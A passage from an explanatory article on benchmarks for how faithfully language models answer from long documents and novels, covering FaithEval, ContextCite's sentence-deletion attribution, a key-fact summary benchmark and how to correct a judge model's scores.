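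Generated pairs are also easier. Without any special training, Qwen2.5-7B got 51% of CLIPPER's test pairs right and 24% of NoCha's. Outlines include only fairly prominent events, while a human reader can ask about details that no outline would include. After training on 16,000 generated claims, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 28% to 76% on CLIPPER's own test, but only from 16.5% to 32% on NoCha, or from below chance to slightly above it. A verifier trained on synthetic errors could likewise improve much more on synthetic tests than on human-written ones.

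### Sources that contradict what the model knows

Researchers can also take an existing question and change the source. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) does this in three ways, using multi-paragraph passages instead of books. About 2,400 problems have an *unanswerable* context. For example, the question is about commuters in Dallas in 2009, but the passage gives figures only for 2015. Another 1,500 have an *inconsistent* context, made by joining the original passage to a version that supports a different answer. The last 1,000 have a *counterfactual* context, a passage written by GPT-4o to support a wrong answer option for a school science question, such as that a branch floats because wood is magnetic.

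The prompt tells the model to use only the context, and to answer "unknown" or "conflict" where that applies. A program then checks the reply for the expected words. GPT-4o got 60% of the unanswerable problems right and 93% of the inconsistent ones. On the science questions, it chose the true answer 96.3% of the time with no passage, but followed the counterfactual passage only 47.5% of the time. People who read a sample of the passages found the intended answer 95% of the time. A model may be less likely to follow a passage that says wood is magnetic than a contract with an unusual definition, so 47.5% is probably a low estimate of how often GPT-4o follows ordinary documents.

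Matching words avoids a judge's biases but can misclassify replies. For the unanswerable problems, Ming and colleagues also report a looser count that accepts several other expressions, including "not", so a reply of "carpooling, not transit" would count as declining to answer. The looser count raised the score of Phi-3-medium, a small open model, from 7% to 25%, but changed GPT-4o's by only 0.2 points.

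Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to report conflicts also lowered its accuracy on ordinary passages that contained no conflicts, from 90% to 85%.

### Removing parts of the source

Deleting text from a source can show which parts an answer depends on. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random sets of sentences and measure how probable the model's original answer still is. If p is that probability, and vᵢ is 1 when sentence i stays and 0 when it goes, they fit

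log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

Each weight w measures how much the answer depends on one sentence. Suppose two sentences have weights of 2.2, all the others have weights of 0, and b is −2.2. The answer then has a probability of 0.9 with both sentences present, 0.5 with either one removed, and 0.1 with both removed.

The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, which suits the problem, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a source of 98 sentences. Deleting sets of sentences also helps when two sentences state the same fact, because deleting either alone changes little, but some of the random sets will include both.

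Long sources require a lot of computation. Each deletion removes about half the text, so running 32 deletions on a 100,000-token novel means processing about 1.6 million tokens for one answer. A novel with thousands of sentences would probably need more than 32.

An answer that depends on the source isn't necessarily supported by it. Suppose an annual report says that the company opened an office in Oslo, the capital of Norway, in 2015:

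| Statement in the answer | Depends on the source | Supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| The Oslo office opened in 2015 | Yes | Yes |
| The Oslo office closed in 2015 (a misreading) | Yes | No |
| Oslo is the capital of Norway (the model would have written it anyway) | No | Yes |
| Oslo has about 700,000 inhabitants (from memory) | No | No |

Faithfulness depends only on the last column. A removal test would give the misreading a high score and the statement about Norway a low one, so its scores don't measure faithfulness. A checker can still use them to decide which parts of the source to read. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a language model verified its own statements much better when it received the sentences that had led to them. This method again relies on a judge, though the judge reads a few sentences instead of the whole source. Like a citation checker, it can miss evidence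 outside those sentences.

### Key facts from a whole book

Most of the tests so far have short answers. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores longer ones against facts extracted beforehand. It uses 16 recent novels averaging 101,000 tokens, cut into 4,000-token chunks. For each chunk, GPT-4o listed key facts at three levels: a *root* (the central theme), *branches* (supporting ideas or plot strands) and *leaves* (details). GPT-4o then removed any that were unsupported, subjective or trivial, and wrote questions from the rest. The model under test gets the whole novel and answers each question with a summary.

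*Recall* at each level is the share of key facts that the summary includes. *Faithfulness* is the share of the summary's sentences that are accurate, and can also be calculated for each level. Suppose a chunk has one root, three branches and six leaves. A six-sentence summary correctly states the root, two branches and two leaves, and adds one invented sentence. Its recall is 1 for the root, 0.67 for the branches and 0.33 for the leaves, and its faithfulness is 5/6, or 0.83. Unlike the scoring in *Summary of a Haystack*, this method penalizes invented sentences. The models that Deng and colleagues tested did worst on the leaves.

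GPT-4o judges both measures using only the chunk and its key facts. This is cheaper and easier than judging against the whole book, and Deng and colleagues report over 90% agreement with experts. But the model under test has read the whole novel, so it may add a true statement from another chapter that the chunk doesn't support. Each question also comes from a single chunk, so the test rarely covers claims that combine distant passages. GPT-4o wrote the facts, filtered them, wrote the questions and judged the answers, and it was also one of the eight models under test. When GPT-4o passed a fact as faithful, experts agreed 99.3% of the time, so serious errors in the key facts are unlikely. But GPT-4o could still do better on questions it would itself think to ask.

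### What a built test can do for a system in use

These tests measure how a model or a judge performs on tasks whose answers are already known. They can't score an arbitrary answer, such as one a model gives a lawyer about a real contract. ContextCite works on any answer, as long as the developer can get the model's probabilities, but it doesn't determine whether the answer is faithful.

Built tests are most useful for choosing a model before release. A developer can make the task more realistic by planting invented facts in company documents that match the length and format of what users will supply, and by including questions with no answer. And if the developer invents new facts for each round, a model can't have seen the test in training. Karpinska and colleagues keep most of NoCha private for the same reason.

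Paired claims can also supply the error rates needed to correct a judge's scores, with less labelling than a calibration set of real answers. If GPT-4o judges a system's claims about novels and passes 70% of them, its error rates on NoCha (a sensitivity of 0.775 and a specificity of 0.759) imply that 86% of the claims are true. But the judge may catch real errors less often than it catches the false claims in the pairs. If its specificity on real errors were 0.65, the true share would be 82%. Determining which specificity applies requires labels on the system's own answers.
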